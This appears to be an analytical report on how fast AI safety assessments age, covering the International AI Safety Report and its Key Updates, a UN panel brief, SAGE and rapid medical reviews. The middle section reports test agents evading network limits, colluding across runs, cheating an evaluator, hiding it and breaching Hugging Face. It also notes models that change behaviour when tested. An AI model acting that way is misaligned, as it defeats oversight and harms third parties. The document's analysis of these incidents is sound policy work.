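Of the fifteen claims, five are still true, six are understated and four are overtaken. These shares can't be generalised to the reports as a whole, because the sample is small and choosing the claims took judgement. The types of claim are more informative. All five that still hold are about disagreement, ignorance or difficulty, and none of them contains a number. None of the fifteen turned out to be an exaggeration, so an official guessing how to correct an old edition should have assumed that AI was more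 capable than that edition described.

Three of the four overtaken claims come from the February 2026 edition, even though it is newer than two of the other reports. This is partly because it was written to be more specific. Bengio writes in the foreword that it draws on new research to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts. A forecast with a score and a year can be visibly wrong within months, while a statement that risks "could emerge" took up to 21 months to go out of date. Specific claims are still better to publish, because readers can tell when to stop relying on them.

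It is harder to tell whether the reports were outdated on loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio reported a broad consensus in January 2025 that current AI lacked the capabilities for it, and Bengio and colleagues made the same point in February 2026. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the risk grows significantly as systems get more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. These statements are compatible, because the risk can grow even while current AI lacks the capabilities for it. But a minister who read only the February report would probably worry less than one who read only the July report.

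### Do the conclusions outlast the numbers?

Someone defending annual reports could reply that officials do not need the latest score, but do need to know that AI is improving quickly, that tests are unreliable and that experts disagree, and that these conclusions last for years. The sorted claims largely support this. An official who read the interim report in May 2024 and nothing since would misjudge what AI can do but would still know fairly well which questions remain open.

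However, some of these conclusions last because no result could have contradicted them. In May 2024, the UK government listed slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as possibilities that experts supported. The January 2025 report gave the range as "anything from slow to extremely rapid", and the 2026 edition included a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration. These statements give governments a reason to prepare for several futures, but writing them did not require reading any of the year's research.

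Conclusions about uncertainty can also become outdated. The interim report treated AI-enabled hacking as something that might emerge and noted that researchers debated its likelihood. By February 2026, criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in their operations, and the remaining uncertainty was how much difference it made.

A more serious problem for the reply is that some conclusions depend on the numbers. When Bengio and colleagues explained why current AI could not cause a loss of control, one of their reasons was that agents reliably fail on longer tasks. But the length of task that agents could handle had more than doubled before the report came out. The conclusion may well still have held, because causing a loss of control would also require several other abilities. Readers could not assume so without checking the newer figures, though, and the report did not indicate that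 this part of the argument would become outdated sooner than the rest.

One could reply that policymakers act on the numbers in the edition they have. At the launch of the UN report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Governments that follow this advice will use the July figures, even if those figures are out of date. A documented case of a government making a worse decision because of an outdated figure would be stronger evidence than a speech. The companies that act most directly on test results, by adding safeguards when a model nears a danger threshold, run their own tests before release and do not depend on an annual report.

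The counter-reply is most convincing on timing. Bengio and colleagues projected that, if the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, AI would handle software projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028 and projects lasting days by the end of the decade. Both projections assume an 80% success rate and start from tasks of about half an hour. Getting from half an hour to a 40-hour working week takes a little over six doublings. AI would therefore handle week-long projects by the summer of 2029 if each doubling took seven months, or by the start of 2028 if each took four months, the fast end of the range that the UN panel gave in July.

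Both estimates are uncertain, though they point in the same direction. A labour ministry planning retraining programmes would have more than three and a half years from the cutoff under the first estimate, but just over two under the second. Any of the four reports would have been current enough for a decision such as whether to set up a national body to test AI. But for deciding how soon that body must be ready, the February estimate needed checking against newer data within five months.

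## What do the Key Updates add between full reports?

Two Key Updates gave readers of the first full AI Safety Report some help with that kind of checking. The report's team published the First Key Update, on AI's capabilities and some of its risks, on 15 October 2025, more than eight months after the report came out. The Second Key Update followed on 25 November and covers safeguards and risk management.

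In the foreword to the October update, Bengio explains that the format exists because AI is moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and significant changes can happen within months or even weeks. Bengio and colleagues gave a second reason in an article published the same day. They argued that people get used to each advance so quickly that they find it hard to keep a realistic sense of how fast AI is improving. In January 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new, and nobody knew how much they would matter. By October, millions of people used them every day without thinking about it. Comparing October with January helps people see the pace of improvement in a way that news about one model at a time does not.

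### How the team produced them

Both updates are small next to the edition that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026.

| | First Key Update | Second Key Update | 2026 full edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 15 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Topics | Capabilities, selected risks | Safeguards, risk management | All of these, plus forecasts and societal resilience |
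| Length | 32 pages | 28 pages | 220 pages |
| References | 168 | 175 | 1,451 |
| Writers | 18 | 13 | Over 30 |
| Other reviewers named | 5 people | 3 people | 71 people and about 50 organisations |

The team kept the updates short by covering fewer topics. The updates cite nearly as many references per page as the full edition. They have about five to six, and the full edition has between six and seven.

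Everyone who wrote the updates also worked on the 2026 edition as a writer or adviser. The updates were therefore probably in part a by-product of drafting that edition, which would explain why both updates came out in the autumn. Planning for the edition lasted until July 2025, so there may have been no full writing team before then.

The international Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback on both updates, as it does on full editions, and both updates list the same 23 senior advisers. The updates differ from the full editions mainly in their outside review. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues thank 18 companies, about 30 civil society organisations and 71 individual reviewers. The two updates together name eight individual commenters, all of whom are among the 71.

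It is unclear whether any organisations reviewed the updates. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) credits four Australian organisations as contributors, but the update itself does not list them. All four reviewed the 2026 edition, so the department may have meant the project as a whole. The press release for the October update, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, similarly credits over 100 experts, but that figure is for the whole report, and only 18 people wrote the update.

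Neither update gives the length of its review, but the dates of the sources set a rough limit on how long the last stages took. The November update cites papers from October 2025, so at most eight weeks passed between the newest evidence and publication. Some of the test scores in the October update were from August, which made them six to eleven weeks old. The lag for the February edition was nine weeks. New evidence therefore doesn't seem to have reached print much faster in the updates than in a full edition. Their main advantage was adding two more publication dates.

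The November update also contains a few slips. Its citation for China's AI safety framework leads to a Californian law in the reference list. One caption dates a chart's models to July 2025 or earlier, but the chart includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August. Neither affects a finding.

### What they changed

The October update revised the explanation of why AI was improving. Bengio reported that many of the year's biggest gains had come from inference scaling, which was still a new approach in January, and from training that rewards models for solving problems correctly. Developers had previously relied more on building larger models. Bengio and colleagues wrote that this shift has important implications for governance. For example, it matters for any rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

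However, the summary of the October update slightly overstated the role of new training techniques. It credited them "as opposed to developers building larger models", but the body noted that the four largest training runs so far had all produced models published in 2025. The February edition was more balanced. Bengio and colleagues wrote that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, but that more computing power in the initial training still helps.

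The claim about biological weapons is a good one to follow from one report to the next. The January 2025 report mentioned one company's raised risk rating. By October, three companies had added protections, and Bengio explained how their reasons differed:

- Anthropic could not show that Claude 4 Opus had crossed its danger threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would show this. It added measures against theft of the model and against its use for making weapons.
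- OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent could help novices make biological weapons, but could not rule it out.
- Google DeepMind decided that the technical knowledge of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was enough to count as an early warning sign.

Google DeepMind had found what it considered a warning in its tests, while the other two companies acted because their tests were inconclusive. Bengio also warned that many studies of the risk had not been peer reviewed or independently repeated, and that experts disagreed about whether current AI would help realistic attackers much.

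Later versions dropped these distinctions. In the November update, Bengio wrote that all three companies had acted because their tests could not rule out misuse, though he added details of the protections, including tighter security and real-time monitoring. In the list of key developments that opens the February edition, Bengio and colleagues refer only to "multiple AI companies" and give the same single reason. An official deciding what should trigger extra protections would learn more from the October text than from that list.

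The companies had already described their decisions in their own documents before October, but the update put the three decisions side by side, along with the doubts about the evidence, nearly 16 weeks before the full edition. It also compared studies that seem to conflict. In large workplace experiments, for example, software developers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks, but in a study of 16 experienced developers, those using AI took 19% longer. Bengio suggested that the 16 may have gained less because they already knew their code well. This kind of comparison would be hard to get from company announcements.

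The November update gave a new description of company practice. Bengio counted at least 12 companies with a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will test and control its most capable models. The number had more than doubled in 2025. These frameworks often define a dangerous level of ability and list what the company will do if a model reaches it, from restricting access to pausing development. But many of the measures are voluntary, and Bengio cited a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

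In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues again gave the number 12, but this time for companies that "published or updated" a framework in 2025. Both statements can be true, but only the earlier one shows that most of these companies had just adopted a framework.

Some findings in the updates soon needed revising. In October, Bengio wrote that a small number of studies had found models that could detect when they were being tested and change their behaviour, but he stressed that the evidence came mainly from laboratories. Less than four months later, Bengio and colleagues reported that this behaviour had become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before a model's release.

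### What they left out

The team chose topics where it saw significant new evidence. The October update has sections on biological risk, cyberattacks, AI companions, jobs and the monitoring of AI systems. Its introduction also mentions laboratory evidence that AI is getting better at influencing people's beliefs, but no section discusses it further. Bengio left societal resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) to the February edition.

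The team narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition, dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the January 2025 report had covered. Readers who relied on the January chapters on these subjects got neither a proper update nor a replacement.

A more basic limitation is that the updates describe what is new without marking what no longer holds in the January report, so readers have to find the outdated statements themselves. Bengio's note on o3 in the January report was more helpful because footnotes linked it to particular statements. When an update doesn't mention a topic, readers also can't tell whether the team checked the old chapter and found it sound or didn't check it. Even a one-page list of withdrawn and unchanged findings would have helped, though the team would have had to reread the whole report to write it.

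The updates were also poorly timed. None appeared for more than eight months, then two came out within six weeks, and the full edition followed ten weeks after the second. In early October 2025, an official reading the latest version was relying on evidence at least ten months old.

Extending the earlier formula for the age of the newest evidence gives an estimate of the effect of an update's timing. If the lag is L months and one update appears m months into a twelve-month cycle, the average age is L + (m² + (12 − m)²)/24 months. The table assumes a two-month lag for both updates and full editions.

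| Schedule | Average age of newest evidence on a topic |
|---|---|
| No update | 8 months |
| One update after 8.5 months (capabilities, October) | 5.5 months |
| One update after 10 months (safeguards, November) | 6.3 months |
| One update after 6 months | 5 months |
| Two updates on the same topic, after 4 and 8 months | 4 months |

The October update came late, but it still achieved most of the reduction in average age that a single update could. Moving it to the middle of the year would have lowered the average by only half a month more. Covering capabilities in both updates, evenly spaced, would have lowered it by a month and a half, but safeguards would then have had no update unless the team did twice the work. For a reader who needed the information in a particular month, the average matters less than the long gap before October.

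### Since February 2026

There appears to have been no Key Update since the February 2026 edition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, still describes the November report as the second of two. By early December 2026, ten months had passed since the full edition, longer than the gap before the first update. Bengio's stated aim in November 2025 was to inform decision-makers "continually", according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. If the updates were a by-product of drafting the next edition, long gaps after each edition are to be expected unless someone pays for a team to keep working in between.

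The organisers do not seem to have announced a date for a third edition. If they keep to a yearly schedule, it will come out in February 2027. But the first two editions each appeared shortly before an international AI summit, and the next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). An edition published a few weeks before that summit would come about sixteen months after the second. Without another Key Update, the newest evidence in the series would by then be eighteen months old.

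## Can an expert panel respond to a single event within weeks?

The UN panel can respond to an important event before its next annual report. In September 2026 it published its first thematic brief, on how AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The brief came out nine and a half weeks after the breach became public.

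### What the panel may publish

The panel's powers come from resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under it, the panel issues one annual summary report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". The panel issues these briefs separately, and the United Nations describes them as an additional product, although the resolution, read literally, makes them part of the annual report. The resolution does not limit the number or length of the briefs or specify what kind of event calls for one. The panel cannot cover military AI, so it could not write a brief on an accident with an autonomous weapon.

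The panel may also update the General Assembly on its work up to twice a year, through discussions between the co-chairs and member states rather than further reports. Governments could use these discussions to ask for a brief on a recent event, but the panel decides whether to write one.

The panel also decides how to check its own work. Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and left the panel to write its own procedures, whereas IPCC member governments set the rules for their panel. Oweke, who earlier represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote before the first report that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The resolution calls for credibility and rigour in everything the panel issues, but it doesn't specify reviewers or a review period for briefs.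 This saves time but leaves readers dependent on whatever checks the panel chooses.

Members' three-year terms began on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, a little under twenty weeks later, and the brief on 21 September, almost twelve weeks after that. The next annual report is due in May 2027, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York. The Manushya Foundation, an advocacy group, criticized the pace, saying the preliminary report was drafted in three months and calling it "a citation collage".

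### From disclosure to brief

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), dates the first public disclosure to 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its infrastructure. OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, together with an independent investigation by METR.

| Date | Event | Days since disclosure |
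|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Earliest agent activity that the brief covers | |
| 1 July 2026 | Panel's preliminary report | |
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 0 |
| 26 August 2026 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 41 |
| 21 September 2026 | Panel's thematic brief | 67 |
| May 2027 | Panel's next annual report | About 300 |

The panel could hardly have written a reliable brief in the first 41 days. Until METR reported, people believed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR found that roughly 700 had done so over six days in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). It also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. A brief published in early August would have understated the number of attackers by a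 factor of several hundred. It would probably also have treated the attack as an isolated fault, when hundreds of agents had been sharing information.

The panel published its brief less than four weeks after METR's investigation came out. That is under half the lag of the February 2026 safety report, although the report covers a whole field rather than one incident.

The table also shows a delay that no assessment body can shorten, because a panel can only respond to events that someone discloses. The activity began in May, and outsiders learned of it between six and eleven weeks later. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI launched its preliminary report on 1 July, agents had already begun to misbehave in OpenAI's tests, but the report's example of such behaviour still came from the laboratory. The panel notes on the web page for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and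 the Risk of Losing Human Control*, that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

Governments could get the facts of the breach from METR in August. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and earlier research, and collected no new evidence. It contributed an explanation of how training can produce such behaviour and a review of how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage comparable risks. For a ministry without AI specialists, that explanation may be more useful than the incident report. Without the brief, the ministry would have had to wait until May 2027 for the panel to provide one.

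### An advance unedited version

The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version". The UN normally uses this label for a text released before UN editors have corrected it, and often before it has been translated. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports that the panel hurried because it wanted world leaders to have the brief while they were in New York for the General Assembly's High-level Week.

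The label concerns editing, so readers can't tell from it whether outside experts checked the science. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), mentions no outside review of the brief. As with the annual report, no UN body had to approve the text. This removed a possible source of political pressure, but it also meant that one fewer group read the text before publication. The 2026 safety report, by comparison, had over a hundred outside reviewers.

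The panel promises to post updated versions at the same web address and list the earlier ones below. This suits an early text because a government that has quoted the first version can see what changed. At the end of September, the page still had only the 21 September version. No later finding appears to have overturned the brief's account of the incident, probably because the panel had waited for METR's investigation.

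### What happened and what might follow

The panel makes fairly narrow factual claims about the breach. It says that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. It also says that the agents compromised parts of both companies' systems and that no human directed the individual steps.

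The panel separates these facts from its discussion of what more capable agents might do. It defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. People did stop the activity in this case, so the panel presents the incident as a warning of one possible route to loss of control. It argues that stopping these agents does not prove that humans could stop more capable ones. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the lack of an estimate as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

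The panel also explains why the agents behaved as they did. Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The breach itself is enough to establish the capability and the permissive environment, but the misaligned goal is harder to establish because investigators have to infer it from what the agents did and wrote. To make that inference, the panel relies on wider research into reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers intended.

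The press release and news coverage were less careful. In the press release, the panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a much broader claim than one incident can support. Xinhua put that claim in its headline. A UN News story, carried by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), dated the hack of Hugging Face to "between May and July", although the direct attack took six days in July. Neither news story quotes anyone outside the panel.

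### Reactions

The warmest response came from the National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon. Its long article *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), published in English and Arabic twelve days after the brief, treats the panel's work as a scientific warning with lessons for human rights. This is some evidence that a fast brief can reach public bodies far from the companies involved, though it doesn't show that any government changed a decision.

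Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) were much more critical in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They accept that the agents broke into another company's systems, but object that the panel presented a failure of security and corporate oversight as a new technical problem. In their view, the system did what its developers had built it to do. They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly. They would have started by asking who built and deployed the agents, and what incentives those companies had to secure them properly.

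The panel concedes much of this. In its press release, it calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and in a note in the brief it attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment. However, it calls agents' tendency to adopt their own goals the "more insidious and grave concern", and the breach alone doesn't show whether that ranking is right. Ordinary security work would prevent most repeats if weak security was the main cause, but if training gives agents goals of their own, better security will help only until agents learn to get around it. Evidence from similar agents in well-secured environments would help distinguish between the two explanations.

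Tucker and colleagues also criticise the brief's language. The brief has a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but elsewhere the panel writes of agents "recognising a safety conflict" and "willingly" risking their own reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues argue that an agent's written reasoning only reflects what is plausible given its training data and the text in front of it, so nobody should read intentions into it. The break-in happened whether or not they are right, but their objection has some force against the panel's claim that agents can "knowingly violate safety instructions", because that claim probably depends on what the agents' written reasoning reveals.

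The dispute over remedies is partly about the panel's mandate. Tucker and colleagues believe that companies' liability for misbehaviour already gives governments enough reason to act, without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. The panel's brief discusses civil liability, but notes that it is difficult to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one company. The panel could not have recommended a liability law, because its reports must not prescribe policy, but it could have given the subject more space. The balance of topics in a brief influences readers even when it makes no recommendations.

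Other critics questioned the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had raised the subject in July in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests when nominated and throughout their terms, and Oweke counts four of the forty whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. These ties don't show that anyone influenced the brief, which is unflattering to OpenAI. But they matter more for a fast publication than for a slow one. If few or no outsiders comment on a draft, readers have to rely more heavily on its writers to avoid a slant that hundreds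 of commenters might have noticed.

### A faster model: SAGE

The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings scientists together to advise ministers in a crisis, worked much faster during the COVID-19 pandemic. It first met about the new virus on 22 January 2020, three weeks after China reported a cluster of cases and before the UK had confirmed any. By March it was meeting about twice a week.

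SAGE could move at that speed because it advised one government in private and did not have to write up each discussion for publication. This meant that outsiders could not check its reasoning. The government released some of the scientific papers from 20 March but held back the minutes until 29 May, more than nine weeks after it announced the first lockdown. The UN panel published its whole brief in about the same amount of time.

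Publication was quicker by the autumn. On 21 September 2020, SAGE listed a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown among the measures that ministers should consider introducing immediately. The minutes came out three weeks later, on 12 October, the day the government announced a system of local restrictions instead. The public could then see that ministers had chosen milder measures than their advisers had put forward.

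SAGE also made a serious error early on. According to its minutes, it estimated on 16 March 2020 that UK cases were doubling perhaps every five to six days. A week later, it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. Over two weeks, cases would multiply about sixfold at the first rate and about sixteenfold at the second. The error was partly due to old data. On 13 March, SAGE had noted that its modellers were receiving figures five to seven days late, and that the UK probably had more cases than SAGE had thought.

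SAGE's frequent meetings allowed it to revise its mistaken estimate within a week. The UN panel has no comparable routine, and its first brief avoided a similar error about the number of agents only because the panel waited. The panel could publish a page of confirmed facts and open questions within days of a disclosure, and a full brief once investigators have reported. Nothing in resolution 79/325 would prevent it from issuing both. IST already has a scale for the initial page, running from Level 0 for normal operation to Level 5 for a fundamental compromise of control.

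## How much accuracy is lost when a review is done quickly?

A page of confirmed facts can appear within days because, unlike a systematic review, it doesn't have to weigh all the research on a subject. To measure how rushing affects a systematic review, medical researchers have repeated finished reviews with some steps left out and compared the answers.

Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, measured how long 195 full reviews took from their registered start to publication. The reviews came from PROSPERO, a public register where medical teams announce their reviews in advance. The mean was 67 weeks, or about fifteen and a half months, and the range was 6 to 186 weeks. The true average is probably higher, because teams often do some work before the registered start and the sample excluded reviews that were still unfinished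 in July 2014.

Some of this time adds little to accuracy. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, which covers reviews of animal studies, reports that authors planned to finish in a median of 6.8 months but took 11.5 months to submit the review to a journal and 16.2 months to publish it. Rapid reviews appear sooner if they bypass journals. *What are the best methods for rapid reviews of the research evidence?* (Haby, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) reports a median production time of two months for rapid reviews in a public repository and eight months for those in journals.

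### The usual shortcuts

The rest of the time saved comes from asking a narrower question or skipping steps. In a full review, two people usually screen the search results, each independently reading titles and abstracts to decide which studies to keep.

| Shortcut | Error it invites |
|---|---|
| Searching one database instead of several | Missing studies that the database does not cover |
| Including only recent studies | Missing older studies, sometimes most of the evidence |
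| Including only studies in English | Missing results from other countries |
| Leaving out unpublished studies and informal reports | Overstating effects, since published trials tend to show larger ones |
| One screener instead of two | Rejecting relevant studies with nobody to notice |
| One person extracting the data | Copying errors that reach the results |
| No appraisal of study quality | Giving weak studies as much weight as strong ones |
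| No outside review | Keeping mistakes and slanted readings that the team cannot see |

In medicine, leaving out non-English and unpublished studies seems to reduce accuracy the least. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* examined 129 meta-analyses (statistical poolings of several studies) on child health. Only 4.4% of the included studies were not in English and 1.9% were unpublished, so excluding them would remove little evidence. *An overview of methodological approaches in systematic reviews* reports that leaving out informal and unpublished work had little or no effect on most pooled results.

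Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the last two shortcuts in the table. Haby and colleagues gathered 87 reviews and studies of rapid methods, and none tested what happens when a team skips appraising study quality. Haby and colleagues did not look at outside review of the finished text.

### Shorter searches

*Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues, 2018) tested 14 shorter ways of searching on 60 randomly chosen Cochrane reviews of treatments. The shorter searches used different combinations of three medical databases, with or without checking the reference lists of the studies they found. When any of the 840 searches missed studies, the researchers recalculated the results and asked Cochrane authors whether the conclusion would change.

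When a loss of certainty counted as a change, searching only the database Embase changed 27% of conclusions, and the most thorough of the short searches changed 8%. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues had decided to tolerate at most 10%, and even the best search failed this test because its 95% confidence interval, 3% to 18%, extended past that limit. Conclusions were reversed much less often, in about 2% of cases (interval 0% to 9%) when the search combined two databases, or one database with reference lists.

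In *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches*, Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2020) examined the numerical results, rather than the conclusions, of 47 Cochrane reviews. Depending on the abbreviated search used, 34% to 79% of the pooled estimates were identical to the originals. In 6% to 13%, the effect changed direction or there was no longer enough data to calculate it.

The largest test, *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019), simulated the effect of shortcuts on 2,512 Cochrane reviews. It removed the studies that a shortcut would have missed from each review's main meta-analysis, pooled the rest again and compared the new odds ratio with the original. An odds ratio expresses how much a treatment changes the odds of an outcome such as death.

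| Shortcut | Studies kept | Odds ratio changed by less than 5% | Changed by 5–20% | Changed by 20% or more | No usable data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed only | 89% | 81% | 8% | 7% | 4% |
| Last 20 years only | 77% | 71% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Last 10 years only | 46% | 39% | 13% | 18% | 30% |
| Last 5 years only | 25% | 19% | 12% | 19% | 49% |
| No trials with under 100 people | 52% | 46% | 14% | 15% | 25% |
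| Largest trial only | 16% | 34% | 21% | 43% | 2% |

Searching only PubMed, a free database of biomedical research, did the least harm. A five-year limit left about half of the meta-analyses with no usable data, but reviewers would notice that problem. Errors from using only the largest trial are harder to notice because this method nearly always produces a result. In 43% of cases, that result differed from that of the full meta-analysis by at least a fifth.

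The shortcuts made real effects harder to detect more often than they created false ones. Searching only PubMed caused 2.1% of the meta-analyses to lose statistical significance and 0.6% to gain it. Using only the largest trial raised those figures to 13.7% and 3.0%. Marshall and colleagues found little or no average bias for or against the treatments.

The simulation may understate the loss of accuracy because it assumed that a search finds every relevant study in PubMed, which is optimistic. Marshall and colleagues cite an analysis of 120 reviews in which MEDLINE, PubMed's main component, contained 92% of the relevant studies, but the reviewers' searches of it found only 73%. However, some of the changed results may have been improvements, because the missing studies were often worse than the rest. Among trials outside PubMed, 65% had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they randomly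 assigned patients, compared with 49% of those in PubMed.

Shorter searches also probably don't save much time. Marshall and colleagues cite a survey in which librarians needed an average of five hours to adapt a search to another database, which is very little in a project lasting more than a year. Searching fewer databases also leaves fewer abstracts to screen, but Marshall and colleagues could not measure how much time that saves. They suggest that rapid reviews may be fast mainly because of experienced teams, firm deadlines and narrow questions.

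### One screener or two

*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial with 280 participants from Cochrane's online volunteer platform. After a training exercise, each participant received 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. Together they made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, and the researchers compared these with the relevance decisions already made in two published reviews.

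Single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies (95% confidence interval 9% to 19%), while pairs missed 3% (1% to 5%). Pairs also let through more irrelevant abstracts, 31% compared with 21%, so adding a second screener means more reading at the next stage.

Experience probably matters as much as the number of screeners. *Single screening versus conventional double screening* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) combined four earlier evaluations. Experienced reviewers working alone missed a median of 3% of relevant studies. Less experienced ones missed 13%, the same as Gartlehner's volunteers, and the worst single result was 58%. These medians are rough because they come from only nine reviewers.

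Missing some studies doesn't always change a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites two studies on the effect of single screening, where only one person screens each abstract. In one, single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six screenings. In the other, which used software to put the abstracts most likely to be relevant first, single screening didn't change any conclusions.

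*Characteristics of studies falsely excluded during single-reviewer abstract screening* (Affengruber, Emprechtinger and colleagues, 2026) analysed 924 decisions on 73 studies to look for features that the wrongly rejected studies share. If such features exist, a team could use a second screener only for the abstracts most likely to be wrongly rejected.

### A review with forty relevant studies

Suppose that a search produces 1,000 abstracts and 40 of them are relevant. This is close to the average in Borah and colleagues' study, where about 3% of search results ended up in the review. At Gartlehner's rates, one screener misses five of the 40 and passes on 200 irrelevant papers for someone to read in full, while two screeners miss one and pass on 300. Adding the second screener therefore saves four relevant studies but requires screening 1,000 abstracts again and reading about 100 more papers.

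Whether missed studies change the conclusion depends on how clear the full result is. Suppose 40 equally large studies have a pooled result Z standard errors from zero. If a method misses k of them at random, the pooled result of the rest lies on average Z√(1 − k/40) standard errors from zero, with a standard deviation of √(k/40). A result above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. The table applies this to a clear result (Z = 3) and a borderline one (Z = 2.2), using the miss rates from Gartlehner's trial and Marshall's simulation.

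| Method | Studies lost out of 40 | Chance that a clear result stops being significant | Same for a borderline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two screeners | 1 | Under 1% | 9% |
| One screener | 5 | 1% | 39% |
| PubMed only | 5 | 1% | 39% |
| PubMed only and one screener | 9 | 8% | 52% |
| Last 10 years only | 22 | 47% | 74% |
| Last 5 years only | 30 | 70% | 84% |

Losing five studies is unlikely to change a clear result but could well change a borderline one. Combining two mild shortcuts raises the risk for a clear result from 1% to 8%, because the smaller sample makes the result less certain and more exposed to chance. This matters because rapid reviews usually take several shortcuts at once, while most of the tests changed one step at a time.

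The median meta-analysis in Marshall's sample had four studies, far fewer than forty, so losing one meant losing a quarter of the evidence. Studies are also not always lost at random. If 35 published studies find an average improvement of 20% and five unpublished ones find none, the average across all 40 is 17.5%, and a review that omits the five overstates it by a seventh.

When a conclusion depends on one study, such as the only report of a serious side effect, the chance of missing that study is the miss rate, 13% with one screener and 3% with two. Finding many other studies doesn't reduce it. If two studies report the side effect and the screener's mistakes are independent, the chance that one screener misses both is below 2%.

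### Whole reviews compared

Direct comparisons of rapid and full reviews are rarer than tests of single steps. Marshall and colleagues cite a 2018 study of 16 pairs of reviews on the same questions. The rapid reviews included fewer studies, gave less detail and reported their methods less well, but most pairs reached similar conclusions. In one of the two exceptions, two rapid reviews did not highlight a link with early deaths that the full review had identified. In the other, the full review had left out a key study.

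Sixteen pairs are too few for a reliable error rate, since two exceptions are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to nearly 40%. The comparison was also retrospective, so the two teams in a pair could differ in skill, search dates and the exact question as well as in speed. Haby and colleagues, who found the same general agreement in other comparisons, noted that a prospective study was still needed, and none appears to have come out since.

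Full reviews are also an imperfect standard of comparison, because many reviews described as systematic take some of the shortcuts in the first table. *Restrictions and their reporting in systematic reviews of effectiveness* found that 54% of reviews published outside Cochrane had restricted the language of the studies and 31% had restricted the publication period. Cochrane reviews did so much less often, which makes them a better standard for the tests above, but *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* reports that they took a median of 2.4 years from protocol to publication.

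### How much error will decision-makers accept?

*Trading certainty for speed* (Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 325 people who make health policy decisions or write medical guidelines. Respondents compared a full review that took 18 months and was certain to be right with a rapid one that took three months and might be wrong, then gave the highest risk of a wrong answer they would accept for the faster review.

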